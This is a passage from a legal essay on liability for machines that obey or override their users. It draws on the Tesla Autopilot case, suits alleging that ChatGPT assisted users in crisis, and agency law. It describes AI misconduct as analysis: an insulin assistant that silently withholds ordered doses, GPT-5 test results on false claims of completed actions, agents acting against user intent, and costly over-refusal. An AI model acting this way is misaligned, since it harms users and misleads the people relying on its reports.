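In a post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) argued that any other car would also have kept moving, because "the driver was telling it to 'go.'" It said that an ordinary consumer could not expect a car to do what no car could do, and that Florida law judges a design by the technology available when the product was made. The car had detected the Tahoe only through what Tesla calls "shadow mode", which collects data for developing future features and cannot brake or steer. Tesla added that braking for objects outside the lane would have made cars stop more often for threats that did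 not exist, and that the plaintiffs had not contradicted its evidence on this.

The risk of false stops is a strong answer to the braking claim, and complaints to NHTSA, many of them about Teslas, support it. It is a weaker answer to the other two claims, because preventing drivers from starting Autopilot on a country road does not cause false stops. Tesla responded that more than 70 models on sale in 2019 had driver assistance and only one, the Cadillac CT6, restricted it to mapped roads. Tesla considered the Cadillac a different sort of product because drivers could take their hands off the wheel, but the Cadillac still shows that the restriction was feasible. Tesla also argued that it deserves a new trial if any one of the theories the jury heard lacks support in the evidence, so the weakness of the braking claim could matter on appeal even if the other claims are sound.

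Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, which does not appear to have ruled yet. In the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed in support of Tesla, the Chamber and three other trade groups argue that consumers who were steering and accelerating would not have expected the car to "retake control", and that a large verdict will discourage companies from adding safety features at all. The second argument resembles Geistfeld's concern about a tax on safety measures, but the jury could reasonably have accepted the plaintiffs' account, in which Autopilot was a convenience that made McGee less careful and Tesla was liable for failing to contain the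 danger it had created.

A driver's order can also be more or less emphatic. McGee never pressed the accelerator more than 20% of the way down, and Autopilot kept steering. In a more recent crash in Texas, a Model 3 ran into a family's home and killed a 76-year-old woman. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that federal investigators found the driver had pressed the accelerator fully, which "overrode" Autopilot. A full press looks like a clearer command to go, and so a better reason for the car to obey, but it may also be among the orders most likely to be wrong, because drivers who mistake the accelerator for the brake press it hard too.

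Tesla has won other cases by blaming the driver. In 2023 a California jury cleared it in the first trial over a death that plaintiffs attributed to Autopilot. Tesla argued that the driver had been drinking and that there was no proof he had turned the system on, according to Fortune (2023). Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that *Benavides* was the first of these trials in which the victim was a third party. Jurors may be more willing to deny compensation to a reckless driver than to a woman who was standing at the roadside.

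### Chatbots that went along with the user

The plaintiffs in several suits against OpenAI allege that ChatGPT kept cooperating with users in danger when it should have refused, ended the conversation or called for help. The plaintiff in *Garcia* had made a similar complaint about a companion app, but these suits concern a general-purpose assistant. No jury has yet decided whether the allegations are true.

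The earliest prominent case is *Raine v. OpenAI*. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old California high school student, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued in San Francisco on 26 August, claiming wrongful death, strict products liability and negligence. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports their allegation that OpenAI had technology to block users who wanted copyrighted material but chose not to use it in conversations about self-harm. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, but that nothing stopped the conversations or alerted anyone.

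If true, the allegation about copyright would help the parents show a reasonable alternative design, because OpenAI would already have built the mechanism and would only have needed to apply it elsewhere. OpenAI could reply that the two tasks differ. A request for song lyrics is fairly easy to recognise, and wrongly refusing one does little harm. A person who mentions suicide may be in danger, or may be a novelist, a worried friend or someone who has recovered, and cutting off a person in danger could itself do harm.

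In its formal answer in November 2025, OpenAI called the death a tragedy and denied that ChatGPT caused it. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports the company's position that the chatbot directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had shown risk factors for several years before he used it. OpenAI also argued that he had misused the product in breach of its terms. The referrals could help OpenAI by showing that ChatGPT did not simply agree with him, but they could also help the plaintiffs by suggesting that the system repeatedly detected a danger and that its usual response was not working. McGee's 23 lockouts raised much the same difficulty for Tesla.

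*Raine* is one of the twelve coordinated suits in San Francisco. The judge who coordinated them also paused them until the court assigned a trial judge, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). No ruling on the merits of *Raine* appears to have followed.

Some of the other suits involve harm to people who never used ChatGPT. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. A state case concerns whether ChatGPT contributed to her death, and a federal case, *Lyons v. OpenAI*, concerns whether it contributed to his. Judge Seeborg declined to pause the federal case while the state case proceeded, finding "substantial doubt" that the state case would resolve everything, the Daily Journal (2026) reported in April. The two claims may turn out differently even if they rest on the same conversations, because Adams, like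 the pedestrian in the insulin example, gave the system no instructions and had no opportunity to ignore its advice.

In April 2026 another California court ordered OpenAI to keep a user's account suspended until a further hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). The man's former girlfriend alleged that he had used ChatGPT to harass her and that it had fed his delusions about her. Judge Harold Kahn's temporary order was an emergency measure and not a finding that ChatGPT is defective, but while it lasted, OpenAI could not lawfully serve the man at all.

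A suit from October 2026 resembles the dosing example. The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT practised medicine without a licence by designing a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure medication that was keeping her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. They say the system gave a harmful answer when it should have refused, whereas the insulin assistant withholds medication that the user ordered.

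X.AI, like OpenAI, has been sued over a chatbot that allegedly obeyed its users. In *St. Clair v. X.AI*, a woman alleges that users asked the chatbot to alter photographs of her into sexually explicit images and that it did. She sued the maker, not the users, and pleaded all three kinds of product defect, according to National Law Review's *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?* (2026). The design claim fits her allegations best. After *Benavides*, the manufacturing claim would need evidence that the chatbot departed from its maker's intentions when it made the images.

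States have also begun to sue. Florida was the first to sue OpenAI, on 1 June 2026. Its 83-page complaint alleges that ChatGPT is a dangerous product that contributed to mass shootings and drove users to suicide, and it seeks to hold the chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable (Stan, 2026, *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*). On 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia announced separate suits that share large passages.

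The October suits mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming that its products were safe when they were harmful. This is a consumer deception claim, which does not require the states to prove that a better design existed. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) lists the alleged harms, which include assisting with or failing to discourage violence and suicide, giving dangerous medical advice and encouraging delusions. The states also present the models' flattery as a way of making users dependent on them. In the same complaints, however, the states object to "rogue" agents that commit computer crimes or act against the user's intention, and Iowa has a separate count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. OpenAI must therefore defend itself in a single lawsuit against charges that its systems follow users too readily and that they do not follow them enough.

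Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has taken different positions on the two technologies. While suing OpenAI, he filed a brief asking the Eleventh Circuit to reverse the *Benavides* judgment. He mainly argues against the punitive damages, saying that excessive awards deter useful innovation. Florida law caps punitive damages at three times the compensatory award. That argument is consistent with thinking ChatGPT is dangerous, but he also asked the court to enter judgment for Tesla outright, in a case where the car kept responding to a distracted driver's foot on the accelerator.

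### Whom people blame

Jurors decide many of these cases, so it matters whether people judge a bad override more harshly than a failure to override. Edmond Awad, Sydney Levine and colleagues studied this in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2020). Participants read about hypothetical crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian while a primary driver operated it and a secondary driver could intervene. The researchers varied whether each driver was a human or a machine.

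In one type of crash, the primary driver was on a safe course and the secondary driver wrongly took over and hit the pedestrian. Participants blamed whichever driver made the mistake, human or machine. In the other type, the primary driver was heading for the pedestrian and the secondary driver failed to step in, so both made a mistake. When a human and a machine shared control in these cases, participants blamed the machine less than the human. The researchers worried that juries would therefore be too lenient with faulty automation, and suggested that national safety rules might work better than lawsuits.

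The larger cases fit this pattern to some extent. MCAS intervened wrongly, and Boeing accepted liability without blaming the pilots. In *Benavides*, Autopilot failed to intervene against a driver, McGee, who was himself at fault, and the jury assigned him two-thirds of the blame. But the jury also awarded punitive damages against Tesla, so it was hardly lenient with the company. It had heard evidence about Tesla's marketing and handling of crash data, which participants in a short experiment do not get. McGee's conduct was also bad enough to attract most of the blame whatever people think of machines.

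Later experiments found that people can judge machines more harshly than humans. Franklin, Awad and Lagnado reported in 2021 that people blamed automated vehicles more than human drivers for accidents, regardless of which would have found the situation more difficult. Julian De Freitas and colleagues ran three experiments with almost 6,000 participants about crashes in which the automated vehicle was not at fault. Participants still judged its maker more liable than a human driver in the same position, because they more readily imagined what the automated vehicle could have done to avoid the crash. These studies do not contradict the 2020 result, because they mostly concern cars that drive themselves, with no human at the controls to take the blame, while a chatbot or pump user is always partly in control.

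### What planes and cars can teach about language models

A manufacturer can be sued whether its machine obeys or overrides the user. Boeing paid out over software that overrode pilots, and Tesla faces a $243 million judgment over a car that yielded to its driver. The two risks are not necessarily equal, though. The cases suggest that users are more likely to share liability when the machine obeyed them, because the company can point to the user's order, whereas a user who was overridden has usually done nothing wrong.

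This could distort a company's choice of design. In the earlier insulin example, obeying a mistaken order causes $2,000 of harm and overriding a correct one causes $500, so overriding is safer when more than 20% of flagged orders are mistaken. Suppose the pump company expects to pay for a third of the harm from obeying, which was Tesla's share before punitive damages, but for all the harm from overriding. Overriding then costs the company less only when more than about 43% of flagged orders are mistaken. Between 20% and 43%, the company would save money by obeying, but its users would suffer more harm. Punitive damages raise the expected cost of obeying, but they are rare and hard to predict.

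The cases about physical machines are a good guide to some features of an AI assistant. Tesla's cars and ChatGPT both raise the problem of a system that detects a danger and does nothing about it. Tesla answered that the detection was not reliable enough to act on, and OpenAI can give the same answer if its moderation software flags many harmless conversations. Plaintiffs can then ask for an intermediate response. A signal that is too unreliable to justify ending a conversation may still justify sending it to a human reviewer, much as a carmaker might withdraw Autopilot without slamming on the brakes.

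These cases are a poorer guide to the harm an override causes. MCAS crashed planes and phantom braking can cause a collision, but a chatbot that refuses to answer usually leaves the user in the same position as before, free to look elsewhere. Nobody seems to have won damages for a physical injury caused by a chatbot's refusal. That may make refusal look less harmful than it is, since people who never received useful medical information are unlikely to know what they missed. No regulator has an equivalent of the steel plate test for chatbots, with an agreed set of harmless requests that a system must not refuse.

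A conversation also gives a company more choices than a control column does. McGee's car had seconds to react to a pedal, while ChatGPT allegedly exchanged messages with Adam Raine over months. It could have asked what he meant, and someone could have intervened between messages. Lack of time to ask is therefore a good defence for a carmaker but a poor one for a chatbot maker. But a chatbot's words injure someone only if a person acts on them, so causation is harder to prove than it was for MCAS, which moved the stabiliser itself.

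An assistant that controls equipment or carries out tasks is more like the plane. A pump user who cannot tell that the software has cut the dose is in much the same position as the Lion Air pilots.

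## Failure to warn and what users must be told about departures

A company that has good reason to let its assistant override users' instructions may still have to tell users about it. Even a well-designed and well-made product is defective if it lacks a warning that its users need, so a warning claim can succeed even if manufacturing and design claims fail.

### What the plaintiff has to prove

The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1205. Strict Liability* (2025), a model jury instruction, lists what a plaintiff must prove in a failure-to-warn claim. The company must have known of the risk when it sold the product, or could have known of it from generally accepted science. The risk must have been a substantial danger in a foreseeable use or misuse, and ordinary consumers would not have recognised it. The company must also have failed to warn adequately, and the missing warning must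 have been a substantial factor in the injury.

California plaintiffs can bring a failure-to-warn claim in strict liability, negligence or both. The company wins a negligence case if a prudent seller would also have left the warning out, but that is no defence in strict liability. Kristie Carrier pleaded both in *Carrier v. OpenAI* (2026), which she filed over the death of Alice Carrier.

Causation is often the hardest step. A company is not liable if an adequate warning would not have prevented the injury, and it will usually argue that the plaintiff would have ignored one. Many states therefore apply a *heeding presumption*, under which the court assumes that the plaintiff would have read and followed an adequate warning unless the defendant offers evidence otherwise. New Jersey's highest court adopted it in *Coffman v. Keene* (1993). Critics correctly object that many people ignore warnings,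 but the presumption is more believable for some warnings than for others. A pump user would probably notice a screen that showed 4 units after he had ordered 10, but he may well skip a warning on page 60 of the manual.

### Obvious dangers and dangerous designs

A company need not warn about an obvious danger. *Liriano v. Hobart Corp.* (1999), a Second Circuit decision under New York law, shows how narrow this exception can be. Luis Liriano, a 17-year-old kitchen worker, lost his hand in a meat grinder in 1993. Hobart had sold the grinder with a safety guard, but the guard came off while Liriano's employer owned the machine, and the machine had no warning to use it only with a guard. A jury assigned 5% of the liability to Hobart and 95% to the employer, and a second trial assigned a third of the fault to Liriano.

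Hobart's lawyers, who included James Henderson of the Restatement, argued that everyone knows a meat grinder is dangerous. The court found the question close but upheld the judgment. *Liriano v. Hobart Corp*, by Bowbeer and Killoran, explains that a manufacturer could be liable for failing to warn against using the grinder without a guard, even if the danger to the user's hand was obvious. The same reasoning applies to the pump. Its user knows that insulin is dangerous and has probably heard that AI makes mistakes, but he may not know that the assistant can withhold insulin or that he can ask for the rest.

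Whether a danger is obvious also depends on the person facing it. The Second Circuit recalled an 1898 case in which Oliver Wendell Holmes, then a Massachusetts judge, held that a heap of coal on a Boston pavement was sufficient warning of an open coal hole. Justice Knowlton dissented, noting that the accident happened after dark on a crowded street and that the woman who fell in had just arrived from Spain and had never seen coal delivered that way. Courts now generally follow Knowlton's approach, which matters for AI systems because their makers and newest users have such different ideas of what is common knowledge.

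A warning does not excuse every design. *Remove Child Before Washing* quotes the Restatement (Third)'s commentary that warnings are not "a substitute for the provision of a reasonably safe design". Under that commentary, a manufacturer that can reasonably design a risk out of its product must do so instead of warning about it. Some courts, however, have read a sentence in the commentary to the older section 402A to mean that a product with an adequate warning can never be defective. New Mexico's jury instruction, in NMOneSource's *Obvious or known danger; design and safety device*, is closer to the newer rule. It requires a supplier to use ordinary care to design against even an obvious risk if the supplier could expect users to fail to protect themselves or others. So if the pump company could cheaply have made the assistant ask before cutting a dose, a notice that it does not ask may be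 no defence to the design claim.

### Disclaimers, advance statements and messages at the time

Companies can tell users about departures in a general disclaimer, in an advance statement of when the system will not follow instructions, or in a message when the system departs from an instruction.

The usual disclaimer, some version of "AI can make mistakes", warns the pump user that the assistant might get a dose wrong, but not that it will deliberately deliver less than he orders, which the company doesn't consider a mistake. A user who took the disclaimer seriously would double-check the assistant's arithmetic, find nothing wrong and still receive 4 units. The disclaimer is more relevant to execution errors, but even then it doesn't explain how often they occur, how bad they can be or what he should do about them.

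An advance statement could read, "If the assistant predicts low blood sugar, it may deliver less insulin than you order." A buyer who dislikes this can choose another pump, and a user who remembers it can check the delivery record after each order. A similar sentence would disclose a cap of 4 units per dose. But the user may have read the statement eight months ago, and cannot learn from it which of today's orders the assistant has changed.

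A message at the time could read, "Delivered 4 of 10 units because low blood sugar is likely. Press here for the other 6." The assistant has already acted without asking first, but the user can still correct the dose if he notices the message. In *Benavides*, a dashboard message shortly before the crash did not prevent it. An assistant also cannot announce a departure that it has not detected. If it miscalculates the motor command, its own record may show 10 units, and the screen will then display that incorrect figure to the user. Only a separate check, such as a sensor that measures the flow of insulin, would reveal the error.

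If the assistant gives no notice, the user may make the wrong correction. Suppose that lunch really did require 10 units. He believes he has had them, so when his blood sugar rises he may wait for the insulin to work instead of ordering the missing 6. Afterwards he concludes that 10 units left him 6 short and that this lunch requires 16. The next day he eats the same meal and orders 16. If the assistant fails to flag the order, he receives 6 units too many and may pass out at the wheel. A pedestrian he hits could trace the accident to the assistant's failure to notify him about the first dose.

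The silent departure is therefore the hardest of these cases to defend. The pump already has the amount ordered and the amount delivered, and could display both at almost no cost. Causation is also easier to prove than with a missing disclaimer. The user can testify that he would have ordered the other 6 units if he had seen the two amounts, which is more plausible than testimony that a four-word disclaimer about mistakes would have stopped him from using the pump.

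A company might reply that a user who knows his insulin dose was reduced will undo the reduction and hurt himself. This is a serious argument when his blood sugar is already low and he is confused, but it supports making the remaining insulin harder to get for a while, not letting him believe he has received it.

### What developers are taken to know

A company that paid little attention to its own product can still be liable for failing to warn about its risks. According to cases collected by the Judicial Council of California, the state's courts hold a manufacturer to "the knowledge and skill of an expert in the field" and presume that it knows the results of new research. The manufacturer can defend itself with evidence that nobody could have discovered the risk at the time. In drug cases, it also need not warn about risks that are speculative or too remote to matter.

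AI developers make it easier to prove what they knew by publishing *system cards*, reports on how a model behaved in tests. According to the January 2025 system card for Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, OpenAI ran an early version without safeguards on 100 tasks. The agent made 13 errors, five of them irreversible or possibly serious. OpenAI's examples included setting the wrong date for a medication reminder. The GPT-5 system card of August 2025 covers behaviour closer to a silent departure. OpenAI looked for deception in realistic conversations, including false claims to have done something, and found it in 2.1% of GPT-5 Thinking's responses, compared with 4.8% for the earlier o3. Guo and Wolfe's tests of how well models follow the Model Spec are similar evidence.

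These reports are still useful to a plaintiff even though companies have since replaced the models. A company selling an assistant in December 2026 can hardly say that nobody could have foreseen a problem that OpenAI described in January 2025. It is harder to say how closely the reported problem has to match the injury. A wrong date in a calendar shows that agents make consequential mistakes with ordinary requests, but not that an assistant will override a correct insulin order because it has misread the user's glucose readings. The pump company's own test results would be much better evidence of that.

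The expert standard limits how much using these reports in court may penalise candour, because a developer that tests nothing and publishes nothing still has a duty to warn of risks it could have discovered. Such a developer would avoid having its own report used as evidence against it, which is a real advantage.

A system card is a poor warning to an ordinary user, even though it is good evidence of what the developer knew. Someone with an insulin pump would have to find a long technical document about a model whose name may not appear on the pump, then work out what a benchmark percentage means for a mealtime dose. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1244. Affirmative Defense* (2008) sets out a defence for sophisticated users, which protects a company when the plaintiff knew or should have known of the risk because of particular training, experience or skill. The defence might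 apply to a software engineer who builds agents for a living if an agent deletes his files, but it would not apply to most people with diabetes.

### Warnings through deployers and doctors

The card may still be an adequate warning to the pump company. A manufacturer that has no effective way to reach consumers can sometimes rely on businesses down the supply chain to pass on a warning, and a developer that supplies only the underlying model has no screen on the pump through which to warn users. In cases against component suppliers, California courts also consider whether the component is inherently dangerous, whether the supplier helped design the finished product, and whether the finished product's maker could discover the hazard. A developer that sold general access to its model and published frank test results would do fairly well under these factors, while one that helped train the model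 for insulin dosing would do worse.

Under the *learned intermediary rule*, a manufacturer of prescription drugs or implants has a duty to warn the doctor instead of the patient. The patient learns about the product through the doctor, who can weigh its risks against the patient's condition. Many courts extend the rule to other prescription devices, so it may well cover an insulin pump. The company could then satisfy its duty by telling doctors that the assistant reduces some doses, even if a doctor forgot to tell the patient.

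The rule makes sense for warnings given in advance, because a doctor who knows that a patient is an endurance athlete, and that the assistant misreads athletes, can prescribe a different pump or turn the feature off. It makes little sense for a warning given when the assistant cuts the dose at lunch, because the doctor is not there and the pump already shows the patient messages on its screen. In *Perez v. Wyeth* (1999), New Jersey's highest court refused to apply the rule to drugs advertised directly to consumers, partly because the manufacturer was already addressing patients itself. A plaintiff could make much the same argument about a device that shows its user messages all day.

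Patients may also complain that nobody told them AI was involved. *Who is responsible when AI causes harm?*, by the Canadian law firm Torys, predicts such claims and suggests that plaintiffs may prefer them to design claims because defects in complex algorithms are hard to identify. In Canada, these claims require negligence. In the dosing example, telling the user only that the pump uses AI would not help him much, because he needs to know what the pump did with his order.

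### When the company changes the model

Traditional warnings are designed for a product that stays the same after the sale while knowledge about it improves. Section 10 of the Restatement (Third) requires a seller to warn after the sale if a reasonable seller would do so. Wilson Elser's *Revisiting the Post-Sale Duty to Warn* (2016) lists four conditions for this duty. The seller must know of a substantial risk, and the risk must justify the burden of warning users. The seller must also be able to identify the users who would otherwise be unaware of the risk and reach them effectively.

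States vary on how long the duty to warn lasts. California courts have described it as lasting as long as the product is in use. New Hampshire had no governing precedent when the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire considered the question, but the court did not think this necessarily ruled out the claim.

The usual obstacle to warning owners is finding them. A company that made meat grinders in the 1960s may not know who has them now. An AI company with user accounts can show a message to everyone affected the next time they log in, so the burden of reaching them is a weak excuse for not warning them.

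Suppose the assistant at first reduced a dose only when it estimated at least a 60% chance of low blood sugar, and an overnight update lowers that threshold to 30%. Someone who has used the pump for a year without interference now has less reason to expect it than a new customer who has just read the leaflet. Removing a protection can also be dangerous if the user has come to rely on the assistant to catch typing errors. Section 10 does not quite fit, because the company created a new risk rather than discovering an old one. The plaintiff could argue that the update was itself a new distribution of the product, so the ordinary duty to warn applied from the moment the update was released. A note on the company's web page of latest releases would probably reach few pump users.

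In the pending case *Shamblin v. OpenAI*, the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT, after its upgrade to GPT-4o, caused the mental illness and suicide of 23-year-old Zane Shamblin (McGuireWoods, *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong*, 2025).

### Too many warnings

H2O's *Products Liability* points out that because a warning costs so little, leaving one out can look negligent even if it would have prevented only a modest number of injuries. But each new warning makes users less likely to read the others. In an earlier ruling in Liriano's case, quoted in Mondaq's *New Strategies For Winning Dismissal Of A Failure To Warn Claim*, New York's highest court raised this concern about "drowning out cautions against latent dangers" that users might not otherwise know about.

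An AI assistant could easily teach its users to ignore warnings if it reported every departure from their literal instructions, since it often departs in ways that nobody minds. If the pump displayed an alert whenever it rounded 10.02 units to 10, its user would soon stop reading alerts, including the one about the missing 6 units. The pump can record minor changes in a log that he can check, but it should interrupt him about a change that could put him in hospital. Users have presumably stopped reading the notice about mistakes under every chatbot reply, as people do with most notices that never change.

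Henderson and Twerski would require plaintiffs to propose a "reasonable alternative warning", according to an approving review in Jotwell. The plaintiff would have to say what the notice should have been, and the court could then consider whether it would have helped. A user injured because a system overrode an instruction without telling them could meet this requirement with a few words, such as "Delivered 4 of 10 units".

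### Warning claims against AI companies

Plaintiffs suing chatbot companies have a harder time saying what the notice should have been. In *Garcia*, the mother alleged that if she had known of the app's dangers, she would have kept her son from using it and sought other help for him. Character Technologies replied that she had not alleged that she monitored his use of technology, used parental controls or routinely read the warnings that come with software. Judge Conway let the claim proceed. Florida law bars plaintiffs from blaming a warning label's contents if they didn't read it, or the lack of a warning if they already knew the risk. But Conway knew of no authority that required a plaintiff to plead "a history of heeding warnings". The case settled before the mother had to prove what she would have done.

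Adam Raine's parents allege that OpenAI failed to warn users that it put engagement ahead of their safety, according to Husch Blackwell's *Emerging Legal Challenges*. A company is unlikely to give that warning, and OpenAI would dispute that it was true, so the allegation works better as a criticism of the design. A more practical warning might have said that long conversations could weaken the system's safeguards, if the evidence shows that they did and that OpenAI knew it. That warning would have had to reach parents, because a teenager in crisis may be unable to act on it.

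Courthouse News reported that the federal suit over Stein-Erik Soelberg's death also includes a strict liability claim for failure to warn, but Judge Seeborg's April ruling did not address the merits of that claim. No court appears to have decided whether ChatGPT's warnings were adequate.

A woman suing OpenAI over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company argues it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack. A better notice to users would have been little help, since the user was the gunman. The people in danger needed someone to alert the police, and a duty to do that would go well beyond telling customers how a product behaves.

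## Agency law and the scholarship that treats AI systems as agents

In a product liability case, a court compares the insulin assistant with other assistants the company could have built. Under agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others, the court would compare what the assistant did with what its user authorised. An *agent* is someone who agrees to act for another person, the *principal*, and under that person's control. Employees, lawyers and estate agents are examples. American courts usually start from the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), which calls the relationship fiduciary, meaning that the agent owes the principal loyalty.

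### Authority and obedience

An agent has *actual authority* to do something if the agent reasonably believes, from the principal's words and conduct, that the principal wishes it. Section 2.02 extends this to acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives", so the principal need not spell out every step. An order to repair a car's brakes covers choosing a socket but hardly covers opening a laboratory to develop new braking technology, an extreme that Open Casebook mentions.

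Many cases lie between these extremes. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, imagine a manager who tells an assistant at 3 p.m. to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by 9 the next morning, then picks up the phone before the assistant can ask anything. The assistant pays FedEx $150, although UPS would have charged $100 and the postal service $75. Desai and Riedl think the assistant probably had authority, because the manager stressed urgency and set no price limit.

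An agent may use the principal's objectives to fill gaps in an order, but normally not to override it, because section 8.09 requires an agent to comply with the principal's lawful instructions. Suppose a human helper operates the insulin pump and gives 4 units when the user has ordered 10. Authority to give 10 units presumably covers the first 4, so the helper breaches the duty by withholding the other 6. This is still a breach even if the helper was right that 10 units would be dangerous, though the user may then have no injury to sue over.

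The helper also owes the user reasonable care and has to pass on relevant information. Someone who gives all 10 units without warning that they expect the user to faint has obeyed the order but breached these duties. A good helper therefore objects first. If the user insists, the helper can either give the insulin or refuse, since an agent is generally free to quit. Either way, the helper has to tell the user which they are doing.

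Other rules deal with strangers whom an agent injures. Under section 7.07, an employer is liable for torts that an employee commits within the scope of employment. That scope includes assigned work but not an independent course of conduct that the employee does not intend to serve any purpose of the employer. Courts call a minor deviation a *detour* and a major one a *frolic*. A delivery driver who leaves the route to buy coffee is on a detour. If he drives to another city to see a friend, he is on a frolic, and only he is liable if he hits a cyclist there. Someone who hires an independent contractor, and controls the result but not the method, is generally not liable for the contractor's torts.

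### When an agent may depart for the principal's good

An agent has some room to interpret an unclear order. Under section 2.02, if the agent knows what the principal means, that meaning governs. Otherwise the agent must read the order as a reasonable person in the same position would. A helper who hears "give me the usual" and knows that the user's doctor changed the dose yesterday should give the new dose. An order for 10 units, however, is not unclear just because it is unwise. But if the helper saw the user inject his lunchtime insulin and he has plainly forgotten, the helper has reason to doubt that he wants a second dose and can ask him.

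An agent has more freedom in an emergency. Under the older Restatement (Second) of Agency, an agent may do what seems reasonably necessary to prevent substantial loss to the principal if something unforeseen has happened that the instructions do not cover and the agent cannot practicably reach the principal. If the user schedules 10 units for 2 a.m. and his blood sugar drops while he is asleep, an assistant that sounds an alarm, gets no answer and holds the dose back would fit this rule well. At lunch the user is awake and looking at the screen, so the rule does not excuse the assistant's silence. The case is harder if low blood sugar has already confused the user, because the assistant can reach him but cannot rely on his answer.

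People also appoint agents in case they later lose the capacity to decide for themselves. Many states have adopted the Uniform Power of Attorney Act, which requires such an agent to follow the principal's reasonable expectations if the agent actually knows them, and otherwise to act in the principal's best interest. The act covers money and property, not medical treatment, but its order of priority is a useful model for protective departures. The user's order is normally the best evidence of what he expects. If last month he turned on a setting that blocks any dose likely to cause low blood sugar, the assistant also has evidence of a considered wish that conflicts with the order. Best interest matters only when there is no such evidence, so a general belief that people want to stay healthy would not justify cutting the dose of someone who has just said what he wants.

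### Programs as instruments

None of these rules applies directly to software. An agent must be a person, which includes companies and governments because they can hold legal rights and obligations. Under a comment to section 1.04, computer programs are at present instruments of the people who use them. In *Agency Law in Cyberspace*, DeMott, the Restatement's lead drafter, compares an "electronic agent" to a typewriter, a calculator or a fax machine. She considers a malfunction, even one that nobody anticipated, to have the same consequences for the user as a fault in any other instrument.

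DeMott wrote about programs that made transactions within fixed constraints, two decades before assistants that plan their own work. Her argument depends on legal capacity, which today's models also lack, rather than on how simple the programs were. Desai and Riedl add that software cannot consent to act for someone and does not fear losing its pay or being sued, as a human agent might.

Treating AI systems as agents is therefore an analogy, and its supporters have to choose which rules of agency law to keep. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, want to keep the rules that attribute an agent's acts to someone else. They argue that attribution achieves the practical aims of proposals for AI personhood without giving AI systems legal status, though it requires a principal to whom the acts can be attributed.

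### Finding a principal

In *Machines Without Principals* (2014), David Vladeck argued that existing law works as long as a machine carries out the wishes of an identifiable person or company, but that the most advanced machines would have no such principal. He thought the law fails when a fully autonomous machine, such as a driverless car, causes an accident that nobody directed and no expert can explain. For those accidents he proposed strict liability without proof of a defect, so that victims are compensated and companies face a predictable cost that they can insure against.

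Under Vladeck's proposal, whether an injured user must prove a defect depends heavily on how autonomous the machine is. A pump with a hard cap of 4 units and a pump whose assistant chooses 4 units can put the same user in hospital. He might have to prove a defect in the capped pump but not in the other, although the company made the decision that mattered in both cases.

Karni Chagal-Feferkorn's *Am I an Algorithm or a Product?* (2019) also looks for the point at which an algorithm becomes more than a product, but relies less on autonomy. She considers whether the purposes of product liability, such as encouraging safer design, still make sense for the system. Herbosch counts her among the scholars who favour a special regime for some AI systems, whereas he thinks AI mostly resembles other products and needs only targeted adjustments to existing law. A special regime would also give the parties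 something new to dispute before anyone examined the injury. The dosing assistant would probably remain a product under Chagal-Feferkorn's approach because its maker can test and improve its override policy.

Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, calls the idea of AI agents without principals a legal fallacy. She would treat the principal like an employer, who is liable for harm caused by employees, an analogy she developed in *AI Entities as AI Agents* (2020). In her view, whoever entrusts a risky activity to an AI system should pay for the harm it causes, because the system has no money of its own and its principal can buy insurance. She defines the principal as whoever can best affect the system's behaviour by monitoring, supervising and guiding it. She expects this to be the developer at first and more often the operator or owner as use spreads. If several parties share control, a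 victim could recover the full amount from any of them.

Lior argues that the principal of an AI agent cannot escape liability by pleading a frolic, because AI agents "have no frolics to engage in" when humans coded their purposes in advance. That reasoning fits a robot vacuum cleaner better than a general-purpose assistant, which can adopt intermediate goals that nobody wrote down. Her conclusion may still be right for a different reason, namely that a frolic requires an employee with purposes of his own.

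The employer analogy is more useful to injured strangers than to injured users. If the pump's owner has the most control over the assistant that injured him, he is its principal and has nobody to sue on this theory. If the company has the most control, he can sue it, but section 7.07 makes employers liable only for an employee's torts, so a court would still need some way to decide whether the assistant behaved wrongly.

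### A standard for the machine's behaviour

Much of the law depends on what a person intended, and Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, worry that companies could escape liability by using systems that have no intentions. They propose that the law either presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions or judge it by an objective standard such as reasonable care. They argue that people should not be able to lower their duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI one. If a human doing the same job would owe the highest care, as a fiduciary does, the company that uses the AI should owe it too.

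Scholars who treat AI systems as agents always assign responsibility to people and companies, and their examples soon return to product law. If a language model invents crimes and attributes them to a real person, they compare the model to a defectively designed product rather than a careless journalist. Its designers would have to choose training material carefully, test the model and filter harmful output. Calling the model an "agent" therefore adds rather little, since a plaintiff could bring much the same claim without the term.

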